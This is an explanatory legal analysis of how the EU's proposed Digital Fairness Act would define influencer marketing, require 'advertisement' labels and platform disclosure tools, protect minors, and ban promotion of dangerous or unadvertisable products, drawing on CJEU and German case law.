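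Young people seem to be more receptive. Rundschau Online's *Shopping-Falle Social Media*, a newspaper article on a 2026 German study, reports that 40% of children and teenagers become aware of products through influencers, and almost half through advertising on social media, though becoming aware of a product doesn't necessarily lead to buying it. Their resulting spending can reach €1,200 a year at the top of the range.

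*Marktcheck Influencer* (2025), a report by the Bavarian consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale Bayern, attributes this influence to the relationship followers build with influencers and their identification with the lives influencers present. Younger people, whose opinions may be less settled, often see influencers as authentic and credible role models. A label can tell a 12-year-old that a favourite YouTuber is being paid, but it does not change the friendship the child feels. This is a reason to doubt that labels alone would protect children. Article 11 would add separate restrictions for minors.

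### What does hidden advertising cost consumers?

Campaigners and officials most often quote the European Commission's 2024 Fitness Check, which estimated the financial harm to consumers at €7.9 billion a year or more. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) attributes this harm to unfair practices across the digital environment. IAB Italia's *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), an advertising industry response, lists misleading influencer marketing among these practices, along with manipulative design, addictive features, unfair personalisation and problems with digital contracts. The total comes to about €18 a year for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents, but the share due to hidden influencer advertising is unknown.

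The Commission's estimate that its reforms would save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year has the same limitation. It is larger than the estimated harm the reforms are supposed to reduce, but both figures can be right because the harm figure is a minimum and the savings figure a maximum. The difference between them is therefore not meaningful, and neither figure measures what undisclosed influencer advertising costs consumers.

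Estimating influencers' share of consumers' losses would take more than a count of hidden adverts. A follower might spend €30 on a cream after watching an unlabelled video. If they would have bought it anyway, the missing label cost them nothing. If a label would have stopped them, the loss depends on how good the cream is and what else they would have done with the money. An estimate would therefore need to include how many purchases labels prevent and how much buyers lose on each. The studies of Instagram and Twitter provide only the number of adverts without a label.

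## Who would count as an influencer?

Article 3(15) of the proposed DFA defines influencer marketing as a trader using popularity with an audience to promote products in exchange for payment. Full-time influencers with regular brand deals clearly fit, however many followers they have. It is less clear whether the definition covers someone who posts about free cream they never asked for, launches their own cream, or accepts €50 for a first sponsored video.

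### The four elements

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes two phrases from the definition, "their popularity among their audience" and "in exchange for payment", and mentions no minimum number of followers. The first condition is easy to meet because it doesn't compare the influencer's popularity with anyone else's. A beekeeper with 3,000 followers who trust her advice on hives is popular among her audience, and a company that makes hive tools might hire her to promote them. The 2021 guidance instead describes influencers as having greater than average reach on a platform, which the beekeeper may not have.

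The popularity element would still exclude some paid work. Brands sometimes hire people to film testimonials that the brands publish on their own accounts. If viewers have never heard of the person in the video, the brand is paying for that person's performance, not their popularity. The general rules on misleading advertising would still apply to the brand.

Under the UCPD, "products" includes services, digital content and property as well as goods, so a betting app, an online course and a holiday flat all count. A paid appeal for a political party doesn't promote a product in this sense. Political advertising has its own EU regulation, which has applied since October 2025.

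The DFA definition's wording resembles that of a French law of June 2023. According to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*, that law covers people and companies who use their reputation to communicate content to the public electronically in exchange for payment. The French text even refers to reputation "among their audience", so the Commission may well have used it as a model. But the French law also covers paid promotion of "any cause whatsoever", whereas the DFA's definition covers only the promotion of products.

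Most disputes will probably concern the other two elements, trader and payment. Courts have already interpreted both under the UCPD. According to the Commission's explanatory memorandum, the DFA carries over the directive's substance, so those rulings would probably remain relevant.

### When does someone become a trader?

In the leading case, *Kamenova* (C-105/17), a consumer bought a second-hand watch on an online platform, found that it didn't match the description and tried to return it. The seller, Evelina Kamenova, refused to take it back, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *A person who publishes a number of sales advertisements on a website* (2018). She had eight advertisements online. The Bulgarian consumer authority treated her as a trader and fined her for not giving buyers the information that traders must provide.

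A court in Varna asked the Court of Justice whether someone who publishes a relatively high number of adverts for valuable goods is a trader, according to SCL's *CJEU Judgment on the Meaning of 'trader'*. Recent developments in European Consumer Law (2018), an academic blog, explains that the Court considered neither an intention to make a profit nor several simultaneous adverts enough by itself. The Court left the final decision to the national court but, like its Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, it doubted that the seller, Kamenova, was a trader.

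The Advocate General had suggested looking at frequency, profit and level of organisation, according to Gough Square Chambers' *When online sellers become traders*. The Court gave national judges a longer list. They should consider, among other things, whether the seller:

- sells in an organised way and for profit
- knows more about the products than buyers do
- has to charge VAT
- buys goods in order to resell them
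- receives remuneration or an incentive, for example when acting for another trader.

No single factor decides the matter, and judges may consider others.

These factors suit people who sell watches better than people who recommend watches, but they are not hard to adapt. An influencer who publishes two sponsored videos a week, has an agent and sends invoices with VAT is plainly running a business, while a student who gets a free lipstick twice a year probably isn't. Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in September 2021, when it held that influencers run a business if they use social media to sell goods, offer services or market their own image. On that view, someone can become a trader by marketing their image, without selling any products of their own.

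The term "trader" also includes anyone who acts on behalf of a trader. If a brand pays a student to praise its cream in a video, the student is arguably acting on its behalf, even if they have never made a sponsored post before. On this reading, the trader element would exclude hardly anyone who takes a brand's money, and whether someone counts as an influencer would depend mostly on the payment element.

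On a narrower reading, people act on a brand's behalf only if they represent it in some way, such as by following its script or taking orders for it. A reviewer who accepts a fee but keeps control of the review would then need to qualify as a trader in their own right. *Kamenova* doesn't settle the question, but it treats remuneration from another trader as one factor among several, which suggests that a single fee doesn't automatically make someone a trader.

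### What counts as payment?

The main ruling on payment concerns a promotion that the German department store company Peek & Cloppenburg Düsseldorf ran with the fashion magazine *Grazia*. The promotion invited readers to an evening of private shopping, and the magazine illustrated the invitation with pictures of goods that would be on sale. A separate Hamburg company, also called Peek & Cloppenburg, sued the Düsseldorf company under the ban on hidden advertorials in point 11 of the UCPD's blacklist. *Editorial content* (2021), from Recent developments in European Consumer Law, discusses the ban in connection with the case.

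Point 11 requires payment. The store had not paid *Grazia* any money, but it had let the magazine use the copyright-protected pictures for free. In *Peek & Cloppenburg* (C-371/20, 2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this could be payment. Payment can take any form, provided that it has an asset value and there is a definite link between it and the publication.

*Recent developments in European Consumer Law* (2021) finds the broad reading sensible because point 11 exists to let consumers recognise promotion, and readers are just as unaware of the promotion when the magazine received pictures instead of cash. The case note *#Paidpartnership Means More than Money* (Luzak and Goanta, 2022) applies the judgment to influencers' duty to disclose advertising.

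A free hotel stay in return for three posts clearly passes the Court's test, since the stay has a market price and the deal links it to the posts. Other benefits are harder to classify. For example, a brand with five million followers might promise to share a small influencer's video in return for praise of its shoes. The exposure could be worth more to the influencer than a €100 fee, but it is uncertain whether a court would find that it has an asset value.

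The judgment interprets point 11, not the DFA's phrase "in exchange for payment", but there are good reasons to expect the same broad reading. A narrow reading would let brands avoid Article 11 by paying influencers in goods, such as handbags, instead of money. It would also be hard to reconcile with the Commission's aims, which according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog include making the 2021 guidance, with its broad view of payment, binding.

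The words "in exchange for" may matter more than "payment". They suggest a bargain in which the influencer promotes something because the brand gives or promises something, whereas the Court's "definite link" could be a looser requirement.

### Unpaid praise and tagged brands

On 9 September 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided three cases brought against Instagram influencers who had not labelled posts as advertising. Many of the posts contained "tap tags", which are brand names that appear over the clothes or products in a photo when a user taps it. Tapping a name opens the brand's Instagram profile.

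One of the three, a fitness influencer, had received compensation for a post about a raspberry jam. She lost on that post because she should have made clear that it was advertising. Posts for which nobody could show any compensation were more difficult.

The court reasoned that an unpaid post can promote both the influencer's own business and that of the brand in the picture. It promotes the influencer's business because interesting posts attract followers, and followers attract brand deals. Followers can generally see this for themselves, so the influencer doesn't have to point it out. The post counts as promoting the brand's business only if it is excessively promotional overall, for example because it praises a product without any critical distance. Tap tags alone don't make a post excessively promotional, but a link to the manufacturer's website usually does.

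The court also gave priority to a more specific rule in German media law, which requires a label only if the influencer received something in return. In May 2022 Germany added a similar principle to its unfair competition law, along with a presumption that influencers received compensation unless they can credibly show otherwise.

The presumption addresses a problem that the DFA would also face. Deals are private, and a paid tag looks the same as an unpaid one. If an authority had to prove payment in every case, an influencer with an informal agreement and no invoice would face little risk of enforcement. But if the burden of proof fell on influencers, someone who tagged a brand just because they liked its shoes might have to keep proof that they bought them.

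### Six hard cases

No court has interpreted Article 3(15), so the answers in this table are inferences from its wording and earlier case law. The general rules are those the DFA would take over from the UCPD.

| Case | Would Article 11 apply? | What about the general rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliate commission | Yes, if the influencer is a trader | They apply too |
| Unsolicited free product | Open | They probably apply if the influencer is a trader |
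| Influencer's own brand | Open | They apply, but may not require a label |
| Unpaid tag | No | They may apply, but rarely require a label |
| First paid post by a small account | Open, but probably yes | They apply at least to the brand |
| Computer-generated persona promoting a client's product | Probably yes | They apply to whoever runs the persona |

**Affiliate commission.** A brand that pays 10% on every order through an influencer's link is paying for promotion, even though the amount depends on sales. The post should count even if nobody uses the link and the influencer earns nothing, because the influencer made it under an agreement that promised payment. Otherwise, nobody could know whether a post needed a label until the first order came in.

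**Unsolicited free product.** A skincare company sends 500 influencers a €60 cream that none of them requested, and one of them likes it and makes a video about it. The influencer owed nothing for the cream, so it is hard to say the video was made "in exchange for" it. The same difficulty arises under point 11 of the blacklist.

Whether Article 11 covers an influencer who receives free products could depend on the terms. If a parcel comes with a card saying "post about us and we'll send you the whole range", an influencer who posts in response accepts a deal and would probably fall under the article. A long series of parcels that stops whenever the influencer stops posting looks much like a deal too, even if it was never written down. But a single parcel without conditions may fall outside the article, and an authority would then have to rely on the general rules, under which it usually needs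 more proof.

Taken literally, the definition doesn't cover an influencer who advertises her own brand of cream. She is a trader and uses her popularity to promote a product, but nobody pays her for the promotion, since her customers are paying for the cream.

It might cover her if she sold the cream through a company that paid her a salary, since a company is legally separate from its owner. It would be odd if the owner of such a company had to follow Article 11 while a sole trader with the same cream and followers did not.

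If Article 11 doesn't apply, the general rules exempt her from using a label when the commercial intent is apparent from the context. Swedish and German courts disagree about that exception, and turning the UCPD into a regulation wouldn't by itself end the disagreement, because they would still be applying much the same wording.

Article 11 would not apply to someone who buys a pair of shoes and tags the manufacturer in a post, because they receive nothing for the tag. The general rules would not apply either if the person isn't a trader. They could apply to a professional influencer, who would rarely need to label the post under the German court's reasoning. If the brand offers to send another pair in return for a second post, the tag in that post is no longer unpaid.

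**First paid post by a small account.** A student with 900 followers accepts €50 from a candle shop for one video. The payment and the product are clear, and her small audience doesn't rule her out because there is no follower threshold. It is less clear whether she is a trader. One video is hardly a business under the *Kamenova* factors, and the 2021 guidance treats frequent promotion as a sign of being a trader. She would still count if making a paid video means acting on the shop's behalf, which is the more natural reading when the shop orders and approves the video.

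A follower who buys a disappointing candle is just as badly off if the video promoting it was the student's first paid deal, though legislators might hesitate to apply an EU regulation to a €50 video. An exemption for first posts would also be hard to police, since authorities would need to know about all of an influencer's earlier deals. The shop is a trader in any case, so the general rules apply to it even when it hires a beginner.

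**Computer-generated persona.** An agency creates a digital character with 200,000 followers, and a fashion label pays the agency to dress the character in its jackets. Only people and organisations can be traders, so the character can't be one, though the agency can. A court would probably find that the agency is using "their popularity", even though followers like the character and may never have heard of the agency. Ruling otherwise would let brands escape Article 11 by replacing human influencers with digital ones, and the 2021 guidance already includes virtual entities.

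If the fashion label created the character itself, it would pay no one for the promotion, so the character would raise the same problem as an influencer's own brand.

### News creators

Voxeurop's *Influencers or journalists?*, an opinion piece of November 2026, criticises the DFA for defining influencers only as people who sell, when many YouTubers, TikTokers and streamers report or explain the news. It argues that the law offers them "liability and no voice" and calls on them to form their own organisation. It also calls the definition Europe's first in law, which is true at EU level, although France had one three years earlier.

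The complaint about liability is weaker than it sounds, because Article 3(15) defines influencer marketing as an activity and doesn't make everyone with an audience an influencer for all purposes. If a YouTuber who explains elections spends one minute of each video recommending a sponsor's VPN service, Article 11 would apply to the paid recommendation but not to what she says about the elections. If she took no sponsors, it would impose no obligations on her. Newspapers face a similar rule against disguising paid promotion as journalism.

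The complaint that creators lack a voice in lawmaking is stronger. Newspapers have trade associations and press councils that represent them when lawmakers draft advertising rules, and few independent YouTubers have anything similar. But a consumer law is an odd place to fix that. The European Media Freedom Act, a 2024 regulation on editorial independence, may already protect some professional news creators, because its definition of a media service provider can include individuals.

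News creators would have more reason to worry if Parliament and the Council widened the definition to include influencers' own brands, because many rely on paid memberships for their income. A broad rule on promoting one's own products could require an advertising label whenever a creator asked viewers to subscribe, although most viewers presumably understand who gets the money. Legislators would need to word the rule carefully if they wanted it to apply to an influencer's own-brand cream but not to these appeals.

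### Income from platforms

Influencers also earn money from platforms. YouTube, for example, shares advertising revenue with many video creators. The 15 advocacy groups that wrote a joint letter in July 2026 aimed it partly at this kind of business. According to MLex, the groups wanted users to be able to report violations by "monetized accounts" and argued that "consumers have a right to know the commercial interest behind the content they consume." They also asked for access to independent oversight.

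The proposal that followed four months later would probably leave most platform income undisclosed. A YouTuber who buys a cream, reviews it and earns €200 from the adverts YouTube places around the video is paid for attracting viewers rather than for promoting the cream. She would earn the same amount if she told viewers to avoid it. Her review therefore isn't promotion "in exchange for payment", and Article 11 wouldn't require her to label it.

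There is a reasonable case for leaving this income out. An advertising label shows followers that a seller has paid for the praise. If every video that earned advertising revenue carried the same label, followers could no longer tell a paid recommendation from an independent review. Regular users may also assume that popular videos make money.

The groups' argument is stronger for content that has nothing to do with shopping. A platform that pays by the view gives people a reason to post whatever keeps others watching, such as alarming health claims or invented news. Viewers might judge such a post differently if they knew its author earned money from their attention. Earning money from views is a commercial interest, but a definition based on promoting products doesn't cover it. A separate notice that an account earns money from the platform would serve the groups' purpose better than the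 word "advertisement".

Payment from a platform can still fall within Article 3(15) if it is for promotion. Some platforms run their own shops and could offer influencers a bonus for recommending goods sold there. The phrase "in exchange for payment" does not require the money to come from the manufacturer, so an influencer who took the bonus would be in much the same position as one paid by the manufacturer.

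## How would influencers have to label advertising?

Under Article 11 of the proposed DFA, influencers would have to mark every paid post with the term "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", where followers will notice it. On most social media they would also have to use the platform's own labelling tool. The tool might not be enough by itself, because the large platforms have tended to use other terms, such as "paid partnership".

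### What would count as a proper label?

Article 11(1) would require disclosure that is clear, prominent and unambiguous. A label is clear if followers understand it, prominent if they notice it, and unambiguous if they can't mistake it for something else. The hashtag "#sp", short for "sponsored", isn't clear because many people don't know what it stands for. The word "advertisement" in small grey letters over a grey jumper isn't prominent. Thanking a skincare company for its cream is ambiguous, since people also thank companies that haven't paid them.

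Influencers would also have to make the disclosure "for each communication", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, so mentioning work with skincare brands in a profile would not cover individual posts. This makes sense because followers mostly see posts in their feeds and may never open the profile. Putting "#advertisement" nineteenth in a row of twenty hashtags would not be enough either.

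*Digital Fairness Act, nuove regole per influencer e piattaforme* (Limoncelli, 2026) describes the aim as making commercial collaborations immediately recognisable, so that influencers don't pass off advertising as simple advice or personal experience. An influencer could still describe what a cream did for her skin, as long as she labelled the post as paid for by the company.

The 2021 guidance already rejects most of these weak labels, but the DFA's standard would be binding. Article 11(1) also seems to omit the current exception for posts whose commercial intent is apparent from the context. If so, even a paid video that looks exactly like a television commercial would need a label.

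Read strictly, the rule would also prohibit some clear labels. "Ad" and "paid for by" are at least as plain as "commercial collaboration", but neither is one of the two terms. The Commission's Influencer Legal Hub currently suggests the word "advertising", which doesn't quite match "advertisement" either. It would be petty for an authority to pursue an influencer over that difference, but a competitor might sue in countries such as Germany, where businesses can take each other to court over unfair advertising.

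EU regulations exist in 24 official languages, all equally valid, and each version needs its own pair of terms. German influencers use both "Werbung" and "Anzeige" as labels. If the final German version named only one, influencers who use the other would have to switch. An influencer in Vienna who makes videos in English for followers across Europe would also need to know which language to label them in. The language of the video is the sensible choice, because her audience evidently understands it.

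### The platform declaration tool

Article 11(2) relies on an existing tool. Since February 2024, Article 26(2) of the DSA has required online platforms in general to let users declare that a post is or contains a commercial communication. Once a user has done so, the platform must mark the post so that other users can recognise it as commercial clearly, unambiguously and in real time. The DSA lets platforms choose the mark's wording, although it provides for voluntary European standards for such marks.

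The DSA requires platforms to provide the tool but doesn't require influencers to use it. Article 11(2) would add the matching duty for influencers. *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026), by the Sachverständigenrat für Verbraucherfragen, a council of experts that advises the German government on consumer policy, counts influencer marketing among the problems that the DSA does not address at all. That is slightly too strong, because Article 26(2) of the DSA exists largely for influencers' posts.

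The large platforms all had such tools by 2025. The table shows how they worked then, in the English versions of the apps.

| Platform | What the influencer does | What viewers see |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Switches on the partnership label and can tag the brand | "Paid partnership", with the brand's name if the influencer tagged it |
| TikTok | Switches on content disclosure and chooses between promoting their own brand and someone else's | "Promotional content" for their own brand, "Paid partnership" for someone else's |
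| YouTube | Ticks a box for paid promotion | "Includes paid promotion" for about ten seconds at the start of the video |

A platform's label has some advantages over a word in a caption. The app can translate it, so a Finnish follower of a Spanish influencer can read it in Finnish. It also has a fixed place on the screen, where regular users may learn to look for it. Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also include declared posts in the public archive of adverts required by Article 39 of the DSA. People could use the archive as a starting point for finding out which influencers a betting site had hired.

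The tool's weakness is that it works only if the influencer discloses the deal. The advocacy groups in MLex's report wanted platforms to do the labelling, but the Commission's proposal leaves the first step to the influencer. A practical reason is that Instagram can't detect a bank transfer from a skincare company to an influencer. But it can detect a caption with a discount code and a shop link, and it could ask the influencer whether the post is an advert before publishing it.

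### Would "paid partnership" be enough?

None of the labels in the table uses either of the DFA's two terms. An influencer who switches on Instagram's label would therefore comply with Article 11(2) by using the required tool, but might not comply with Article 11(1), which requires the DFA's wording.

The article could mean that both paragraphs always apply. The influencer would then have to switch on "Paid partnership" and also write "advertisement" in the post. Followers would see two labels for the same deal, which is clumsy but does them no harm.

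The other reading treats Article 11(2) as the special rule for platforms. Using the tool would be enough there, and the two terms would matter only elsewhere, such as in newsletters and on influencers' own websites. This would be simpler for influencers, but the prescribed terms would hardly ever apply, because most influencer marketing takes place on platforms. The Commission seems unlikely to have chosen the words so carefully for such limited use. The first reading is therefore more convincing, and influencers would be wise to follow it until a court or the legislators settle the matter.

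Platforms could settle the question by changing their labels to "Commercial collaboration". This would be easy for a company like Meta, which owns Instagram, and influencers would probably ask for it. But Article 11 would not itself require platforms to change their labels.

New wording would not help viewers who miss the label. YouTube's message disappears after about ten seconds, so someone who follows a link to the twelfth minute of a 20-minute video may never see it. If the influencer recommends a cream in the thirteenth minute, the label is hardly prominent for that viewer. The influencer would do better to show the word "advertisement" on the screen while she talks about the cream.

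### What if the tool is missing or fails?

Some platforms don't have to offer the tool. The DSA exempts small companies, roughly those with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover of no more than €10 million, from Article 26. An influencer on a small video app might therefore have no tool to use, but Article 11(1) would still require her to write "advertisement" on her video.

A larger platform might offer the tool for ordinary videos but not for live streams. The platform could then be in breach of the DSA, and the authorities that enforce the DSA would deal with it. The influencer would still have to tell her viewers about the deal in some other way, because she knows who is paying her and can say so.

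Technical faults are harder to judge. Suppose an influencer uses the platform's labelling tool, as Article 11(2) requires, but a bug hides the label from everyone who uses an older version of the app. If she also labelled the advertising in the video itself, she faces little legal risk. If she relied on the tool alone, an authority could argue that she breached Article 11(1), since it would not need to prove that the missing label misled anyone. Fining her for a fault she neither caused nor knew about would be harsh, and the platform is the obvious party to pursue.

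Influencers would therefore be safest using two labels, the platform's tool for Article 11(2) and one of the prescribed terms in the post itself for Article 11(1). Text shown in a video would also remain if someone downloaded the video and uploaded it elsewhere, whereas the platform's label would usually be lost.

### A skincare campaign, post by post

A skincare maker pays an Instagram influencer €3,000 to promote a new €30 cream. She has to make a two-minute video, three stories (short posts that disappear after 24 hours) and a live stream, during which she gives viewers a code for 20% off. The table is based on the stricter reading, under which she must use both the tool and one of the two terms.

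| Post | Where and when the label should appear | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Tool on before she publishes; "advertisement" on the screen from the start and at the beginning of the caption | Mentioning the deal only in the last few seconds |
| First story | Tool on; "advertisement" on the picture for as long as it is visible | Hiding the word behind a sticker |
| Second and third stories | The same again on each | Assuming that the label on the first story covers all three |
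| Live stream | Tool on before she goes live, if it is available; "advertisement" on the screen throughout, or spoken at the start and repeated often | Announcing the deal once, before most viewers have joined |

The influencer should label each of the three stories, because the disclosure has to accompany each communication. This is the easiest mistake to make, since the stories appear one after another and she may think of them as one advert in three parts. But a follower can leave after the first and come back to the third in the evening, or receive only the second from a friend.

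Live streams have a similar problem because viewers join at different times. Someone who joins in the fortieth minute, as the influencer reads out the discount code, has missed any disclosure she made in the first minute. A label that stays on the screen solves this. If she can't display one, she should at least repeat the disclosure whenever she returns to the cream and before she gives out the code.

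The code doesn't replace a label, because it doesn't show that the company paid her €3,000. If she also earns commission on orders that use the code, any later post in which she uses it to promote the cream would need its own label, even if the original contract didn't mention that post.

Labels need to stay on saved stories and live streams, because these can promote a product for months. Instagram lets users keep stories on their profile as "highlights", and an influencer can save a live stream as an ordinary video. A saved stream is particularly risky if the influencer disclosed the deal only aloud at the start, since viewers of a recording tend to skip ahead and may miss it.

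It is less certain whether comments need a label. If a follower asks under the video whether the cream suits dry skin, and the influencer replies that it does and repeats the code, her reply could count as a separate communication. But it appears directly below a labelled video, where readers can see what it refers to. Requiring another label would be excessive, though she could add one with a single word.

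### Names and addresses

The two terms in Article 11(1) tell followers that a post is an advert, but they don't name the company that paid for it. The E-Commerce Directive fills this gap by requiring that the advertiser be identifiable. The skincare campaign meets this requirement easily because the brand's name is on the jar. The requirement matters more when a video praises a food supplement and links to a shop with an unfamiliar name. Instagram's label can also help identify the advertiser if the influencer tags the brand.

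Influencers may also have to identify themselves. Under the UCPD, an "invitation to purchase" must include the trader's identity and geographical address, unless these are apparent from the context. The skincare video would probably not be an invitation to purchase if the influencer praised the cream without mentioning the price. The live stream probably would be, because viewers learn what the cream is, what it costs and how to get the discount.

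Under Article 7(4) of the DFA, influencers who do not sell directly to consumers would not have to give this address, which may be their home. Buyers of the cream would lose little, since their contract is with the skincare maker and they would return the jar to the company's address.

The exemption covers the influencer's address, not her name or trading name. It would not apply when she sells her own cream through her online shop, because customers need to know where to return it or whom to sue. If she also does a paid live stream, she could leave her address out of the stream but would have to give it in her shop.

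The change would not guarantee privacy to everyone else either. Article 5 of the E-Commerce Directive separately requires providers of online services to make their name, geographical address and email address easily accessible. German courts have applied the national version of this rule to business pages on social networks, which is why many German influencers link to a legal notice from their profiles. The DFA would not repeal that directive, so a German influencer might no longer have to put her address in a post but still have to publish it on a page linked from her profile.

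### Fixed words or flexible standards?

Article 11(1) sets a fixed rule on words and a flexible standard for how visible they must be. Legislators could instead have required only a clear label and let influencers choose the words, much as the law does now.

The Sachverständigenrat für Verbraucherfragen wants more specific provisions. It accepts that the UCPD might cover many of the problems, but finds the directive's general clauses too uncertain for consumers and companies, and suggests adding to the blacklist as one remedy. Fixed wording for labels would provide some certainty. Influencers would know what to write, brands could copy the wording into every contract, and authorities could search captions for it. It would be especially useful to influencers with followers in several countries because, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service, many member states have issued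 their own guidance.

BEUC also wants a label on all advertising. Its director general, Agustín Reyna, said in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* that people expect genuine tips from influencers, "not to be quietly sold the latest anti-wrinkle cream". This is an argument for labels, but not for any particular wording. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) found support for stricter disclosure requirements in the results of the public consultation, but people who want stricter disclosure may still be content with "ad".

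The advertising industry is less enthusiastic about new rules, though its demands are mixed. Medianet's *iab kritisiert Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that iab austria, which represents digital advertisers in Austria, wants the EU to enforce and evaluate its existing laws first. It also wants stronger self-regulation, which would leave the industry room to develop its own labels. But it also calls for uniform European rules for influencer marketing and clearly defined, verifiable terms in the law. Two prescribed words would meet both of those demands, so iab austria may find Article 11(1) easier to accept than much of the rest of the DFA.

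The fixed terms would let a beginner with one brand deal follow the rule without a lawyer. But a paid reviewer who insists on giving her honest opinion may feel that "advertisement" makes her sound scripted. She could choose "commercial collaboration" instead, as many influencers probably would, but that softer term is easier to overlook or misunderstand, particularly for a ten-year-old. Voxeurop's complaint that creators lack a voice also applies here, since small creators would have to use whatever wording legislators choose.

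The usual objection to specific rules is that new technology makes them outdated. *The Impact of A Future Digital Fairness Act on Influencer Marketing*, published in *Computer Law Review International* in July 2026, examines how to write specific rules that can still accommodate new trends. A 2015 law that prescribed where to put a label on an Instagram photo would have been of little use for stories, which Instagram introduced a year later. Article 11(1) mostly avoids this problem because it prescribes the words but not where they must appear, so "advertisement" can be used on a photo, in a podcast or in a new format.

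The greater risk is that influencers who disclose advertising honestly could still break the rule. France's 2023 influencer law, which Inside Privacy cites as a national precedent for clear labelling, originally prescribed "publicité" or "collaboration commerciale", the French counterparts of the DFA's terms. In November 2024 France amended the law to accept equivalent wording suited to the format.

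The EU could do the same, but allowing "equivalent" terms would revive some of the disputes that fixed words are meant to prevent. An influencer would insist that "partner" was equivalent, and a court would have to decide. A short closed list would be better. It could include "ad" and its counterparts in other languages, and drop "commercial collaboration" if tests showed that children don't understand it. Legislators could also require platforms to use a term from the list in their own labels, so that an influencer who switched on the platform's labelling tool would satisfy both paragraphs.

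## Which promotions would be banned, and what protects children?

Article 11 of the proposed DFA would ban influencers from promoting dangerous products and products that are already illegal to advertise under other laws. It would also restrict how they sell to minors. The article doesn't list specific products, although in July 2026 the commissioner in charge had spoken of tackling promotions for plastic surgery, gambling and risky investments. It would do little for children who are influencers, because its rules protect the audience.

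### Urging minors to buy

According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's summary, Article 11(3) would ban influencers from directly urging minors to buy something or to pester their parents for it. "Get this cream today" or "ask your mum to order it" would break the rule in a video for 12-year-olds.

Point 28 of the UCPD's blacklist already bans adverts that directly exhort children to buy the advertised products or to persuade adults to buy them. The DFA would keep the blacklist, so point 28 would continue to apply to all traders and Article 11(3) would largely repeat it for influencers.

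Two German cases show how courts have read point 28. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice ruled against the publisher of an online fantasy game, which had told players to grab a good opportunity and improve their armour and weapons. The court concluded from the informal "du" and youthful slang that the advert addressed children. That is fairly weak evidence, since many German adverts also address adults as "du". In 2014 the same court allowed an electronics shop to offer pupils €2 off for every top grade in their school report. The offer covered the shop's whole range, so it didn't urge children to buy any particular product.

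An influencer who tells young followers to use her discount code on one cream therefore takes a greater legal risk than one whose code works on everything in the shop. Article 11(3) doesn't obviously change this, and it doesn't clearly cover indirect pressure, such as "everyone in your class will have one by Monday".

The proposal might change the age limit. Point 28 protects "children", a word the UCPD doesn't define, so it is debatable whether a 16-year-old qualifies. "Minors" normally means everyone under 18. If point 28 kept its present wording, a games company might be allowed to say something to 16-year-olds in its own advert that an influencer it hired could not say.

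Many influencers have followers of all ages. A gamer who says "go and buy this, guys" to an audience of teenagers and adults could argue that he was talking to the adults. Courts would probably look at his language, the product and his actual audience. He can't easily claim that he didn't know who was watching, because the large platforms give creators statistics on their viewers' ages.

The AVMSD, the EU's audiovisual media law, has a rule that fits influencer marketing better. Freshfields cites its Article 9(1) as an existing limit on advertising content. Among other things, it prohibits adverts that exploit the special trust minors place in parents, teachers or other people. A popular YouTuber rarely needs to tell anyone to buy a product, since showing it on her desk may be enough. Article 11(3) doesn't seem to include a similar rule. An authority could still accuse the YouTuber of undue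 influence, but it would have to prove more.

### Hidden intent and unsuitable products

Article 11(3) would also prohibit influencers from hiding commercial intent from minors, "in particular" where minors make or appear in the content. A typical case is a video of a nine-year-old opening a toy that the manufacturer paid her parents to feature.

Article 11(1) already requires a label on every paid post, so it is not obvious what this rule adds. The rule may cover posts that carry a label but still disguise the advert. Suppose the toy video has "commercial collaboration" in the caption, but the girl calls the toy a surprise birthday present. An adult may work out that the video is an advert, but a seven-year-old who can barely read will believe her. A court could hold that the video hides its commercial intent from the children it targets.

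The ban on presenting products as suitable for minors when they are not is the newest of these rules, because the current blacklist has no equivalent. A false claim about a product's suitability now counts as misleading only if it is likely to affect consumers' decisions, but a breach of the new rule would be unfair whether or not it was likely to do so.

It is easy to show that a product is unsuitable for children when it has a legal age limit or a warning on the package. It is harder with a product like strong anti-ageing cream, which might irritate an 11-year-old's skin and can't do her any good, because no general EU law sets a minimum age for buying it. Legislators could specify whether "suitable" refers only to official limits and manufacturers' warnings or also to medical opinion. Otherwise, dermatologists would have to give evidence in disputes over whether a cream is suitable for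 children.

For the ban to apply, the influencer must also present the product as suitable for children. She plainly does if she films her 11-year-old daughter using the cream, but probably doesn't if she recommends it for her own wrinkles, even if thousands of 11-year-olds are watching. The rule would therefore miss much of the advertising that makes children want adult products.

Video games could lead to many disputes. Elsewhere in the DFA, the Commission wants to ban gambling-like tactics aimed at minors, including the sale of loot boxes (virtual boxes with unknown contents), according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). That ban would mainly concern game companies, but a streamer paid to open loot boxes in front of a young audience and tell them it is harmless fun could breach Article 11(3).

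### Products that no influencer could promote

The remaining bans protect adults too. Article 11(4) would prohibit influencer marketing of products that cannot legally be advertised, including under the AVMSD. Article 11(5) would prohibit it for products that are dangerous under the General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR), the EU's safety law for most consumer goods other than food and medicines.

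Article 11(4) bans only what another law has already banned, because it has no list of its own. The table applies both paragraphs to common examples.

| Product | Could an influencer promote it for payment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes and nicotine vapes | No | EU tobacco laws ban advertising them online |
| Prescription slimming injections | No | EU medicines law bans advertising them to the public |
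| Phone charger that can catch fire | No | It is dangerous under the GPSR |
| Wine | Usually, if the post doesn't target minors | The AVMSD bans alcohol adverts aimed specifically at minors |
| Betting app | Depends on the country | The EU has no general ban on gambling adverts |
| Cosmetic surgery | Depends on the country | The EU has no general ban, but France bars influencers from promoting it |
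| High-risk investments | Depends on the product and country | EU and national financial rules restrict some of them |
| Crisps | Usually | The EU has no general ban on advertising unhealthy food |

The answers that depend on the country assume that Article 11(4) covers national advertising bans as well as EU ones. The word "including" before the AVMSD suggests that other laws count, but doesn't settle whether they must be EU laws. If national bans count, the same paid post for a betting app could breach the DFA in Italy, which bans nearly all gambling advertising, and be lawful in a neighbouring country.

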